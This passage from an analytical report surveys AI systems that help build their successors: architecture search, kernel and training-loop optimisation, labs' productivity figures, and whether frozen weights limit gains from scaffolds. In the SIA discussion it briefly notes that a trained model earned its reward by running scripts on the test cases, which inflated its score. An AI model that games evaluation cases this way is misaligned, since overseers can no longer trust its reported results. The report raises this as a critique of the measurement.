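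Estimating results from small models saves a lot of compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. The small models trained on about 15 billion tokens and the large ones on about 100 billion, so with the difference in model size included, one large run took nearly 60 times as much compute as a small one. All 80 attempts together took less compute than two large runs, not counting the compute used to run the agents.

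A poor estimate can still mislead such a search. When Liu, An and colleagues scored designs only on predicting text, the search found improvements that carried over less consistently to the other tests. The agents also did worse without their scientific backgrounds, without private notes on their own past work, or when every agent got equal turns. The way the agents were organized therefore affected which architecture they found, although all 16 had the same weights.

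Even the 3-billion-weight models have only a ninth as many weights as Qwen3.6-27B, and an advantage at that size can shrink as models grow. These experiments automate a step in making a successor, but the resulting models are far too weak to take over the search that produced them.

### Faster training, one edit at a time

An AI system can also speed up training while leaving the architecture mostly unchanged. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on Gemini models, does this with the same kind of edit-and-test loop that other systems use on scaffolds. Schmid recounts that it made a kernel used to train Gemini run 23% faster. The kernel is a low-level routine that multiplies matrices on a chip.

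The overall saving was much smaller. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it reported a 1% cut in Gemini's training time. Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing, explains the difference. If a part takes up a fraction $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

With $s = 1.23$, a 1% saving implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%. Still, saving 1% on a $100 million training run is worth $1 million, and every later run that uses the kernel saves money too.

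Autoresearch is a simpler loop by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. An agent changes a training program, trains a small model for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. Karpathy ran it on nanochat, a compact program for training a small chatbot. Schmid reports that about 700 experiments yielded about 20 changes that also helped a larger model. Together they cut the time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

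Together, the 20 changes saved 11%, or a little over half a percent each on average. A person could have found any of them, but few would patiently run 700 experiments to find 20 small improvements. An agent can do it in a couple of days. The startup Prime Intellect later scaled the same loop to 10,000 trials and beat the human baseline.

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) used 3,106 experiments to separate the effect of new architectures from that of better training settings, such as the learning rate. It recommends limiting the agent to training settings when the data has a small vocabulary and short sequences, and favoring architecture search when the vocabulary is large and the sequences are long, as in ordinary language. Pepe and colleagues ran an agent on Claude Opus 4.5 that beat the best published score on a benchmark based on autoresearch,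 within the same fixed training time.

All of these loops need a goal that a program can score in minutes or hours. Much of the work of building a frontier model can't be scored that way. Somebody has to notice when a large run behaves oddly, decide whether to trust a result, and choose what to try when each attempt takes weeks. Most of the evidence on this kind of work comes from AI companies' reports about themselves.

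### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed figures. Most of them compare Claude models over time:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Caveat in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | The system for attributing code has gaps |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code measure quantity rather than quality |
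| Speed-up of a small model's training code | About 3x, May 2025 | About 52x, April 2026 | The multiple depends on how slow the starting code was |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 | Claude judges success, and the mix of tasks changes |
| How often a model's next research step beat the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone off track |

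The 80% figure probably understates Claude's share, because some of the code that Anthropic doesn't attribute to Claude wasn't written by hand either. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. But these percentages don't measure how much of the work Claude does. An engineer may spend a day deciding what a program should do and an hour reviewing what Claude wrote, and Claude would get credit for nearly all the lines.

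In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic considers the general picture plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because the evaluator METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic also says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

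The training-code test is the closest of these measures to autoresearch. Claude gets a program that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52x result as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have already tuned a company's own training code, so there is much less room to make it faster. The comparison between models is more informative because each started from the same program, and it shows very fast progress on problems with a clear score.

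Anthropic also gave a team of agents an open question in AI safety: can a weak model supervise a stronger one well? The score is the share of a gap that the method closes,

$$\frac{J - J_{\text{weak}}}{J_{\text{strong}} - J_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $J_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak supervisor's own performance, $J_{\text{strong}}$ is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers, and $J$ is what it achieves under the weak supervisor. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, closing 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and closing 97% would mean 79.4%.

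Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared findings with one another, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. It also doesn't show that the agents did better research per hour, because two people working normal weeks would put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. Part of the agents' advantage is that a company can buy 800 agent-hours more easily than it can hire ten more researchers.

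Some outsiders were skeptical of the report's tone. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw in it "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that Claude makes engineers productive, but it also published several of the facts that count against the most dramatic reading of its figures.

### OpenAI's measurements

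In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built the "research intern" it had been aiming for. OpenAI uses the term for an AI system that completes clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it. Some of these would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher now uses more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000.

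eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the headline figure into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. It also explains, citing the outlet MLQ, that the total includes subagents as well as the agents that researchers start directly. OpenAI states that its figures for agents running at the same time include both.

The figure measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. Suppose a researcher starts one agent, which starts four subagents, and all five run for an hour. That counts as five agent-hours, even if a single agent could have done the job in two. An hour spent on a bad idea also counts in full. A company could raise the number by delegating more wastefully, though the added cost discourages this.

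OpenAI's data on whether tasks succeed is more useful. The company used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and found that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An agent that finishes a day's work after two corrections is very helpful to a researcher who can make them, but it would be much less helpful running unsupervised in a loop, where the first uncorrected mistake could spoil all the work after it.

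Each researcher at OpenAI is also running more experiments on average, with a record in August 2026. The company notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so agents can't account for all of the increase. Attendance has also fallen at the office hours that several teams set up for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them, because coding agents are good at fixing that kind of problem.

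OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures. As agents take over some tasks, the ones that are hard to automate take up more of researchers' time and limit the pace. Running experiments also requires chips, no matter how quickly agents can write the code.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that AI is automating some components of that work while people remain involved.

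Google DeepMind's code figures look much like Anthropic's. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did nearly 75% or more of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that the lab's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

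AI can write most of a lab's code without speeding up the lab's progress much. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time needed to turn an idea into a tested result, and AI makes this part eight times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole process becomes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the process would be only about 1.7 times as fast. If review takes longer because there is more code, the gain is smaller. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

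On November 29, however, The News International reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both this and the October report could be true, though they seem to conflict. The article describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is much broader than a loop that runs on its own. AI can also contribute a lot to progress without accelerating it. If the lab's index would have gained only 7 points this year without AI because easy ideas are running out, and AI adds 3, then the index gains the same 10 points as last year, even though AI supplied 30% of the gain.

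The timing may also matter, because Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and Kavukcuoglu was speaking after several that came out too late for the Argon report to consider. More frequent releases don't by themselves mean that capabilities are growing faster, though, since each release may be a smaller improvement. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) points out that capability trends lag behind improvements in research, which show up only once they have produced a better model. Crediting AI with a change in the trend also requires estimating how much human research and extra computing power contributed.

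The October finding deserves more weight for now because it concerns the lab's overall rate of progress, which is what a claim of acceleration is about. The News International's account of the interview also gives no estimate of how large the effect was. But the October finding covers the period up to the autumn of 2026. If agents began to speed up the lab's research that summer, much of the effect would appear only in later models.

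### Where the gains end up

Agents, often in teams, do the work in nearly all of these cases, and the lasting result is a changed program or model. AlphaEvolve's kernel is code that makes Gemini cheaper to train but doesn't make any particular Gemini model smarter. The saving improves the weights only if the company spends it on more training. A better architecture affects the weights more directly, because the next model is trained with it. Some of the gain is therefore in the human-readable code that produces $W^*$, and some is in $W^*$ itself.

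Successor training combines the two pathways. Agents with frozen weights search for improvements, and a new model is trained using what they find. If the new model is a better researcher, it can do the next search. Anthropic and OpenAI already have a loose form of this loop, since each uses its current models to help build the next ones. People still decide what to work on, judge the results and choose what goes into the next model.

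High-level planning makes up a very small fraction of the text that OpenAI's research agents produce. Schmid cites a Princeton-led study in which agents could do much of the AI research engineering but struggled to choose original and useful research directions.

Anthropic's comparison of next steps gives a more mixed picture. The 64% result came from 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a detour, so the human was easy to beat. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The two samples are skewed in opposite directions, so the success rate on ordinary decisions probably lies in between. The judge was also another Claude.

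Anthropic argues that weak judgment may not hold AI back for long. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. Models might also acquire good research taste, as they have other abilities they once lacked. The first part of this argument fits the evidence from autoresearch, where 20 dull improvements added up to something useful. The argument is less convincing for choosing between large projects, because a wrong choice can waste months of computing power and no quick test will reveal it. People at OpenAI still make those choices and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy each system.

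## Whether a fixed model limits how far improvement can go

Searches that rewrite a scaffold tend to plateau, as AIDE² did in the second half of its run. Perhaps a frozen model limits how well a system can perform, whatever software surrounds it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) develops this idea into a formal argument about coding agents. If the argument is right, self-improvement through scaffolds and subagents will eventually reach a limit that can be passed only by changing the weights.

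### The argument for a ceiling

For a system $(W, C)$ whose weights are frozen, their argument has three steps:

1. Rewriting the scaffold can widen the range of results the system can reach, with no change to the model.
2. For each set of weights there is a best achievable quality, $V^*(W)$, which the system cannot exceed under any scaffold the model can construct.
3. So a system with frozen weights eventually levels off at or below $V^*(W)$, and only new weights or a new architecture can take it further.

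One analogy compares the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools let the craftsman do more without making his hands more dexterous, and in the same way a better scaffold lets a fixed model do more without making the model itself more capable.

The leveling off is simple arithmetic. If $V_0$ is the starting quality and $\eta_t$ is the average gain from revision $t$, then

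$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \leq V^*(W) - V_0.$$

The gains can't add up to more than the room available, so they must shrink toward zero.

Suppose an agent scores 40, its model's ceiling is 60, and each revision closes 10% of the remaining gap. After $n$ revisions the score is

$$s_n = 60 - 20 \times 0.9^n,$$

which is about 53 after 10 revisions and 59 after 30. The next revision would add less than a tenth of a point. Now suppose the company swaps in a new model that raises the ceiling to 80. If the scaffold suits the new model equally well, the next revision adds about 2 points, and ten revisions bring the score to about 73.

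Real progress need not be this smooth. An agent that can't run tests might level off at a score of 50, then start climbing toward 60 after it writes a tool to run them. Someone who saw only the flat score and unchanged weights would have wrongly concluded that the agent could not improve further. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues care most about this case. They argue that freezing the model guarantees an eventual ceiling but not steady behavior before reaching it, so they object to safety rules that call for new tests mainly after training.

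### Testing whether scaffolds widen a model's reach

In one example of a scaffold edit that extends what an agent can do, the agent is held up by a test that passes and fails unpredictably. It writes a small script to isolate the problem and keeps the script. In later rounds, it can check patches it previously had no way to check.

This is plausible, but they have not measured it. They propose an experiment that they call decisive, but they did not run it. It would hold the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can build new tools and keep them. For each scaffold, the experimenters would count the tasks the agent solves at least once in many tries. If the count is higher with richer scaffolds, then those scaffolds widen the model's reach.

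In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared original scaffolds with ones optimized by Meta-Harness, giving models up to 128 tries per task. The many tries matter because a scaffold can raise the first-try score just by making the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

On LawBench, where the model must name the charges in Chinese criminal cases, the optimized scaffold mostly made GPT-OSS-20B more reliable on tasks it could already solve in some tries. The scaffold raised first-try accuracy by 25 points. With 64 tries per task, the model solved 56% of tasks, up from 53% in the original scaffold, gaining seven tasks and losing four. The larger GPT-OSS-120B, in the original scaffold, scored 16 points lower than the optimized small model on first tries but 4 points higher with 64.

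The result is different when a scaffold can fetch new information. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several pages, and one question depended on a page about the film producer George Litto. The original scaffold used its second search to restate the question and never found the page in 128 tries. With the same model, the optimized scaffold instead searched for what the first search had identified. It found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

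Scaffold edits can help a fixed model solve more problems, at least when they let an agent gather evidence, and presumably when they let it run tests. Edits that only rearrange a fixed input seem to do much less. Even the useful edits helped less on hard questions. On the hardest HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-8B solved 71% within 128 tries under the original scaffold and 71% to 73% under the optimized ones. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 78% with the original scaffold.

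Studies comparing ready-made scaffolds report effects of very different sizes. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study in which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models under three coding scaffolds and found that the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. A new scaffold presumably helps most when the old one was hindering the model.

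### Whether the ceiling assumes the conclusion

A fixed model largely does limit how far improvement can go. $V^*(W)$ is the best quality that the system can reach under any scaffold the model can construct, so no such scaffold can exceed it, and going further requires changing the weights $W$. Lean confirms the algebra, but the conclusion follows almost entirely from how $V^*(W)$ is defined.

Models that can change their weights face a ceiling too. Any score out of 100 has a maximum, so gains on it would shrink even for a system that retrained itself every night. The proof does not show whether frozen weights hold a system well below the level that better weights would reach, which is the question that matters here. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on assumptions nobody has measured.

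Some data show agents leveling off. When Claude Sonnet had four rounds to fix bugs, its average gain fell from 0.156 in the second round to 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 means that all tests pass. Part of this decline comes from the experiment's design, because the loop stopped working on a task once it passed, which left fewer and harder tasks for later rounds. In 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, the amount of code changed also fell from one commit to the next. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools show the same decline. People make the big changes first and then polish, so we can't tell from this pattern whether a fixed model is the cause.

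Better evidence comes from a study by Xue and Yang in which a model designs its own improvement process as it runs. This approach beat prescribed procedures when the model was strong but lost to them when the model was of medium strength. We would expect this result if a model's ability limits how much it can gain from rewriting its scaffold.

The phrase "any scaffold the model can construct" also excludes scaffolds built by a person or another model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and raised its average score by 0.275. Some of those scaffolds contained programs that solved the tasks by fixed rules, so part of the added ability came from the builder and was stored in $C$. A model may therefore have a lower ceiling when it works alone than when it uses a scaffold from a stronger model or a person.

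### What more agents add

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also ask whether a group of agents can get past the ceiling. Let $V^*(W, C_i)$ be the best quality that agent $i$ can reach under its own scaffold. If an orchestrator runs $k$ agents and always picks the best output, the highest quality it can reach is

$$\max_i V^*(W, C_i).$$

If three agents have ceilings of 50, 55 and 60, the group's ceiling is 60. The group may get there faster, because the orchestrator can keep whichever revision helped most in each round. The researchers had conjectured that picking revisions this way could sometimes beat the best agent, but while checking the proof in Lean, they found a counterexample in which two agents reach different answers of equal value.

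This result applies only to the best quality reachable, not to the number of tasks solved. Suppose one agent can solve only tasks 1 to 60 out of 100, and another only tasks 41 to 100. Each scores 60 alone, but an orchestrator that always picks the right answer scores 100. The result also covers only a choice between finished outputs, whereas agents in the physics experiment on energy gaps combined one another's partial results.

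Picking the right answer is usually harder than generating it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. The best single model scored 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%.

A majority vote gets every task right only if fewer than half of the agents fail on each one. To see how often that holds, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 workers on 55 real software bugs. The workers all came from one model family, with two Claude models each run five times under each of three ways of giving feedback. More than half of the workers failed on 23 of the 55 tasks (42%), and on at least one task all 30 failed. Within each model, the vote did about as well as an average worker. For Sonnet, the vote failed 14.5% of tasks and the average worker failed 14.7%.

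*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain why more votes add so little. If the votes of any two agents have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ votes are worth about as much as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, thirty votes are worth about three, and no number of further copies brings the total above 3.4.

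The 30 workers all used models from one company, and the kind of feedback made no detectable difference, so the sample was closer to two distinct workers than to 30. With only 55 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the vote's failure rate runs from 29% to 55%. The researchers kept only tasks that their scoring software could handle, which probably made the set easier than the benchmark it came from. The experiment is good evidence that copies of a model share its blind spots, but it can't show how a team of models from different companies would do.

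Other studies suggest that such a team would do somewhat better. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve models and 224 programming problems. Copies of the same model gained least from voting. Mixed teams gained more, but less than half of what they would have gained if their errors had been independent. No team beat the best single model. In the Colombian law test, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more hopeful experiment, in which voting among three versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131.

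### SIA: changing the scaffold, then the weights

If a frozen model limits improvement enough to matter, training its weights should still help after scaffold changes have stopped helping. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change both the scaffold and the weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full logs of an agent that runs on gpt-oss-120b, then either rewrites the agent's scaffold or trains an adapter for gpt-oss-120b's weights. It also chooses the training algorithm.

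| Task | Starting agent | Best earlier system | Scaffold changes alone | Scaffold plus weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying Chinese criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Running a GPU kernel (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 1,161 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (score, higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

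Training helped on all three tasks, most of all on the GPU kernel, a routine used in predicting protein structures. Scaffold changes made the kernel only 1.14 times as fast, and training then made it another 12 times as fast. Hebbar and colleagues report that the trained model used design patterns for the GPU that the original model did not produce under any scaffold they tried.

However, scaffold changes came first on every task, and training began only when those changes stalled, so the version with training had more steps and more compute. No version changed only the weights, so nobody can tell how much of the final score depended on the earlier scaffold work. Claude was also directing changes to a different model, which is closer to the "Teacher" setup in *RSI-Env* than to a model improving itself.

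The scaffold that reached 50.0% on the legal task trained a small conventional text classifier, so even "scaffold changes alone" involved training some weights. During the later training, gpt-oss-120b wrote classification scripts and got its reward by running them on the test cases, so the 70.1% partly measures how well the model adapted to those cases.

The denoising result is the most useful for judging the ceiling argument. After scaffold changes stalled at a score of 0.241, the first trained version of the model added two lines of code that round the estimated gene counts to whole numbers and remove negative ones. Hebbar and colleagues present this as knowledge that training put into the weights. But anyone could have added those two lines to the scaffold, and the score would probably have risen with the original weights, so 0.241 was where this search got stuck rather than the model's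 ceiling.

### All four combinations

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that SIA lacks. It tests old and new scaffolds with old and new weights on 72 travel-planning tasks excluded from both the scaffold search and the training. The table shows average scores, using the better of two adapters for each model.

| Model | Neither changed | New scaffold | New weights | Both |
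|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.323 | 0.442 | 0.454 | 0.449 |

On the smaller model, changing either the scaffold or the weights nearly doubled the score, and changing both did better than either alone. On the larger model, either change alone gave the whole gain, and adding the other made no difference beyond noise. The improvement in the weights depended on the scaffold, though, because the adapters learned from runs that used the new scaffold.

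The two kinds of change fixed different failures. On the smaller model, the new scaffold cut the share of runs that looped or ran out of steps from 64% to 37%. Poor plans rose from 10% to 28% of runs because more runs got far enough to deliver a plan. Training the larger model cut its poor plans from about a quarter of runs to one in twenty.

The scaffold search seems to have stalled at a limit on planning ability that only training could raise, but Tian and colleagues give another reason. The model that proposed edits received a report that detailed loops and blocked actions but did not explain why plans scored badly. A better report might have led to better edits.

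*ScienceBuddy* (2026) gives more direct evidence that training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. With the scaffold held fixed, training raised the share of science problems solved within four tries from 48.3% to 67.8%. Some of this gain may also come from greater reliability, because a model can fail four times on a problem it is able to solve.

### MASS: using one pathway to feed the other

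MASS, a method by Lee, Xu and colleagues, alternates between designing multi-agent workflows and training on them. It goes further than SIA because one model does everything. Each workflow specifies the subagents' roles, the order of calls and what each subagent must report back. After Qwen3.6-27B chooses its best workflow for a training task, it runs that workflow 18 times, ranks the results itself, and trains on the transcripts of the top 15. Before training, the researchers remove the workflow from the orchestrator's prompt so the model learns to work this way without instructions.

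The original model delegated without being told to in 1 of 110 runs, compared with 48 after one cycle of training and 87 after two. On three research tasks held out from training, judges from OpenAI and Anthropic preferred the trained model's work to the original's 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two.

Training also made the model better at designing scaffolds. In 64% of comparisons, the original model got better results with workflows written by the once-trained model than with its own. The original model did the work in both cases, so the gain came entirely from better workflows ($C$), which came from better weights ($W$) in the model that wrote them.

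The gains have limits. Without a workflow, the once-trained model won only 17.3% of comparisons with the original model's best runs, which did use one. That is a harsh comparison, but training clearly hadn't built all the benefits of the workflows into the weights. After two cycles, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified was slightly lower, at 61.1% compared with 62.6%. On MLR-Bench, which asks for complete machine learning papers, the average score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10, mostly because the model finished 50 of 60 papers, up from 31. None of those runs used subagents, so teamwork can't directly explain that gain.

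These results suggest that the two pathways reinforce each other. Better workflows produced better training data, and the new weights then made the next workflow search more productive. A plateau in the scaffold search is therefore a good time to train the model, since further improvement may still be possible.

Newer systems combine the pathways in other ways. *Evo²* (2026) trains the model that rewrites scaffolds and keeps the model that does the tasks frozen. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), a single model with 8 billion weights solves tasks, edits its own scaffold and learns from both.

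### A ceiling too high to matter

Even if a fixed model has a ceiling, that ceiling may be too high to matter in practice. A model that can run code, store notes and call itself any number of times is far more capable than the same model answering one prompt. It can write simulators, check proofs and build on a growing archive of its own results. In principle it can carry out any computation that it can break into steps it performs reliably. With enough inference compute, $V^*(W)$ might exceed what people need for any task, including automating AI research.

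Human history suggests, by rough analogy, that a fixed model could achieve much more with better tools and organization. People's brains are probably not much better by nature than they were tens of thousands of years ago, and most of what people have achieved since then came from writing, instruments and institutions. The analogy is imperfect because a human brain changes as it learns and a frozen model doesn't. The Navier–Stokes run also suggests that a fixed model can achieve more when many copies work on a problem, although OpenAI switched models partway through. Testing one copy on a single prompt would not have shown that 10,000 copies could solve that problem.

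This is a strong reply to anyone who expects frozen models to stall soon, but it depends on two things that are often missing. One is a way to catch mistakes. If each step has a 1% chance of an unnoticed error, a chain of 1,000 steps has about a 0.004% chance of being free of errors, and using more compute to lengthen the chain lowers that chance further. A verifier can fix the problem in mathematics and much of programming, but not when an agent is choosing which research direction is worth six months of work.

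Improvement also depends on finding solutions at an affordable price. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in a million tries, at a dollar per try. The solution is within the model's theoretical ceiling, but finding it costs about $1 million. If a newly trained model succeeds once in a thousand tries, the cost drops to about $1,000. Both models can reach the solution in the formal argument, but the difference in cost matters greatly to a company. The best result a model can reach within a given budget is therefore a more useful measure than its theoretical ceiling, and training can raise that result a great deal even when the model is far below the ceiling.

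The HotpotQA results suggest that this practical limit already affects small models. Even with a better scaffold and 128 tries, an 8-billion-weight model did not match a larger one on the hardest questions. The results are only weak evidence about the strongest models, whose limits could be much higher.

A frozen model could also train a better successor. The frozen model would still have the same limit, but the project would then be using a model with a higher one.

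## Forecasts of which pathway will dominate

A forecast that subagents or changed weights will "dominate" can't be judged without a rule for dividing credit between them. Testing every combination of old and new parts of the system gives a workable rule.

### A two-by-two test

Suppose a company saves copies of its model and scaffold at the start of 2027 and again a year later, then runs all four combinations on the same AI research tasks:

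| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 55 |
| New model | 60 | 80 |

The new scaffold adds 15 points by itself, and the new model adds 20. Together they add 40, which leaves 5 points that neither produces alone:

$$80 - 40 = 15 + 20 + 5.$$

The extra 5 points might appear because the new model can manage fifty subagents but needs the new scaffold to start them. Splitting those points equally brings the scaffold's total to 17.5 and the model's to 22.5. With an equal split, the change that adds more by itself always keeps the larger total, and here that is the new model.

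A forecaster would also have to specify the tasks, the dates and the budget. All four combinations should get the same budget per task, because a scaffold that starts a hundred subagents may score higher mainly by spending more. The company would need a record of who made each change, since a scaffold that engineers wrote by hand does not count as self-improvement.

Two studies already described contain small versions of this test. The table converts all scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

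| Comparison | New scaffold alone | New weights alone | Extra from combining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced by 3.7 | +30.0 | −1.0 | +10.5 |
| Travel planning, Qwen3.5-4B before and after training | +13.3 | +12.6 | −4.4 |
| Travel planning, Qwen3.5-9B before and after training | +11.9 | +13.1 | −12.4 |

In the first row, from the Darwin Gödel Machine, changing the scaffold helped much more than changing the weights. In the travel-planning experiments by Tian and colleagues, the two changes helped nearly equally, and the last column is negative because their gains overlapped. These results provide little evidence about the next few years because the Darwin Gödel Machine started from a deliberately crude scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a single step beyond its predecessor, and the Qwen models received only small adapters.

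### How long each cycle takes and what it costs

| Change | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running subagents | 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes run | Several million dollars |
| Rewriting the scaffold | About 2 hours per proposal in AIDE², about 4 in the Darwin Gödel Machine | About $275 per round in the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Updating weights in place | About 5 hours at Cursor | Unpublished |
| Training a successor | Probably weeks to months | Up to roughly $140 million for the final run |

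The scaffold figures are averages over whole searches. The gap between releases is a poor guide to how long each successor model takes, because a company can develop several at once, as Google presumably did with its Gemini 4 models.

The last figure is a rough calculation, because companies rarely publish what a training run costs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took under $10^{26}$ operations to train. If a chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, $10^{26}$ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or $140 million. Newer chips would lower this figure, while failed runs and earlier experiments would raise it. At these prices, one final training run costs as much as half a million rounds of scaffold rewriting.

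### The case for subagents and scaffolds

The most obvious advantage of scaffold edits is speed, since a company can test hundreds of them while it trains one model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a model of why this might matter, in which the strength of the feedback depends on how much a gain in capability raises research productivity, how long that takes, and how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

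Suppose scaffold edits improve a system by 1% a day. After 90 days it is about 2.4 times as good, a much larger gain than the 50% from a new model released once in that period. But if each day's gain is 5% smaller than the last, scaffold edits add only about 22% over the 90 days, less than the new model adds. AIDE² looks more like the second case, because most of its gain on separate benchmarks came in the first half of its run. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that weight updates can be nearly as quick as scaffold edits, at least when a company fine-tunes an existing model.

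A developer can undo a scaffold edit with one command, and a company can undo a training run by reloading the old weights. But the developer can drop one bad edit and keep the rest, whereas a training run changes many abilities at once, so the company has to accept or reject the whole result.

Scaffold work also doesn't require access to the weights. This is decisive for an outside company and irrelevant inside an AI lab.

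Anyone with money can buy gains by running more subagents, and the price is falling. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $4 million today would cost $1 million in a year and about $60,000 in three. The paper also cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between 5-fold and 13-fold a year. Some of that larger fall comes from better-trained models, so new weights are part of the reason subagents are getting cheaper.

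In the podcast interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown describes multi-agent work as a way to use inference compute in parallel. He considers it much faster than a single agent but less efficient, because a single agent has all the context. Patel, the host, estimates that the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run amount to 4,000 years of one person's full-time thinking, which is too long to wait. He also suggests that very large runs preview what later models will be able to do. If so, subagents may reach many results first, and models with new weights would then produce the same results routinely and at low cost.

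### The case for new weights

New models have brought larger gains, at least over several years. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench rose from about 2% with Claude 2 in late 2023 to 93.9% with Claude Mythos Preview. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% is impressive for two weeks of automated work but much smaller than either of these gains.

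The scaffolds around these models also improved over the same years, and Clark doesn't give scores for the new models in the old scaffolds, so these scores don't show that changed weights caused the whole rise. Still, it is hard to imagine a scaffold that would have raised Claude 2's score to 93.9% at any reasonable price.

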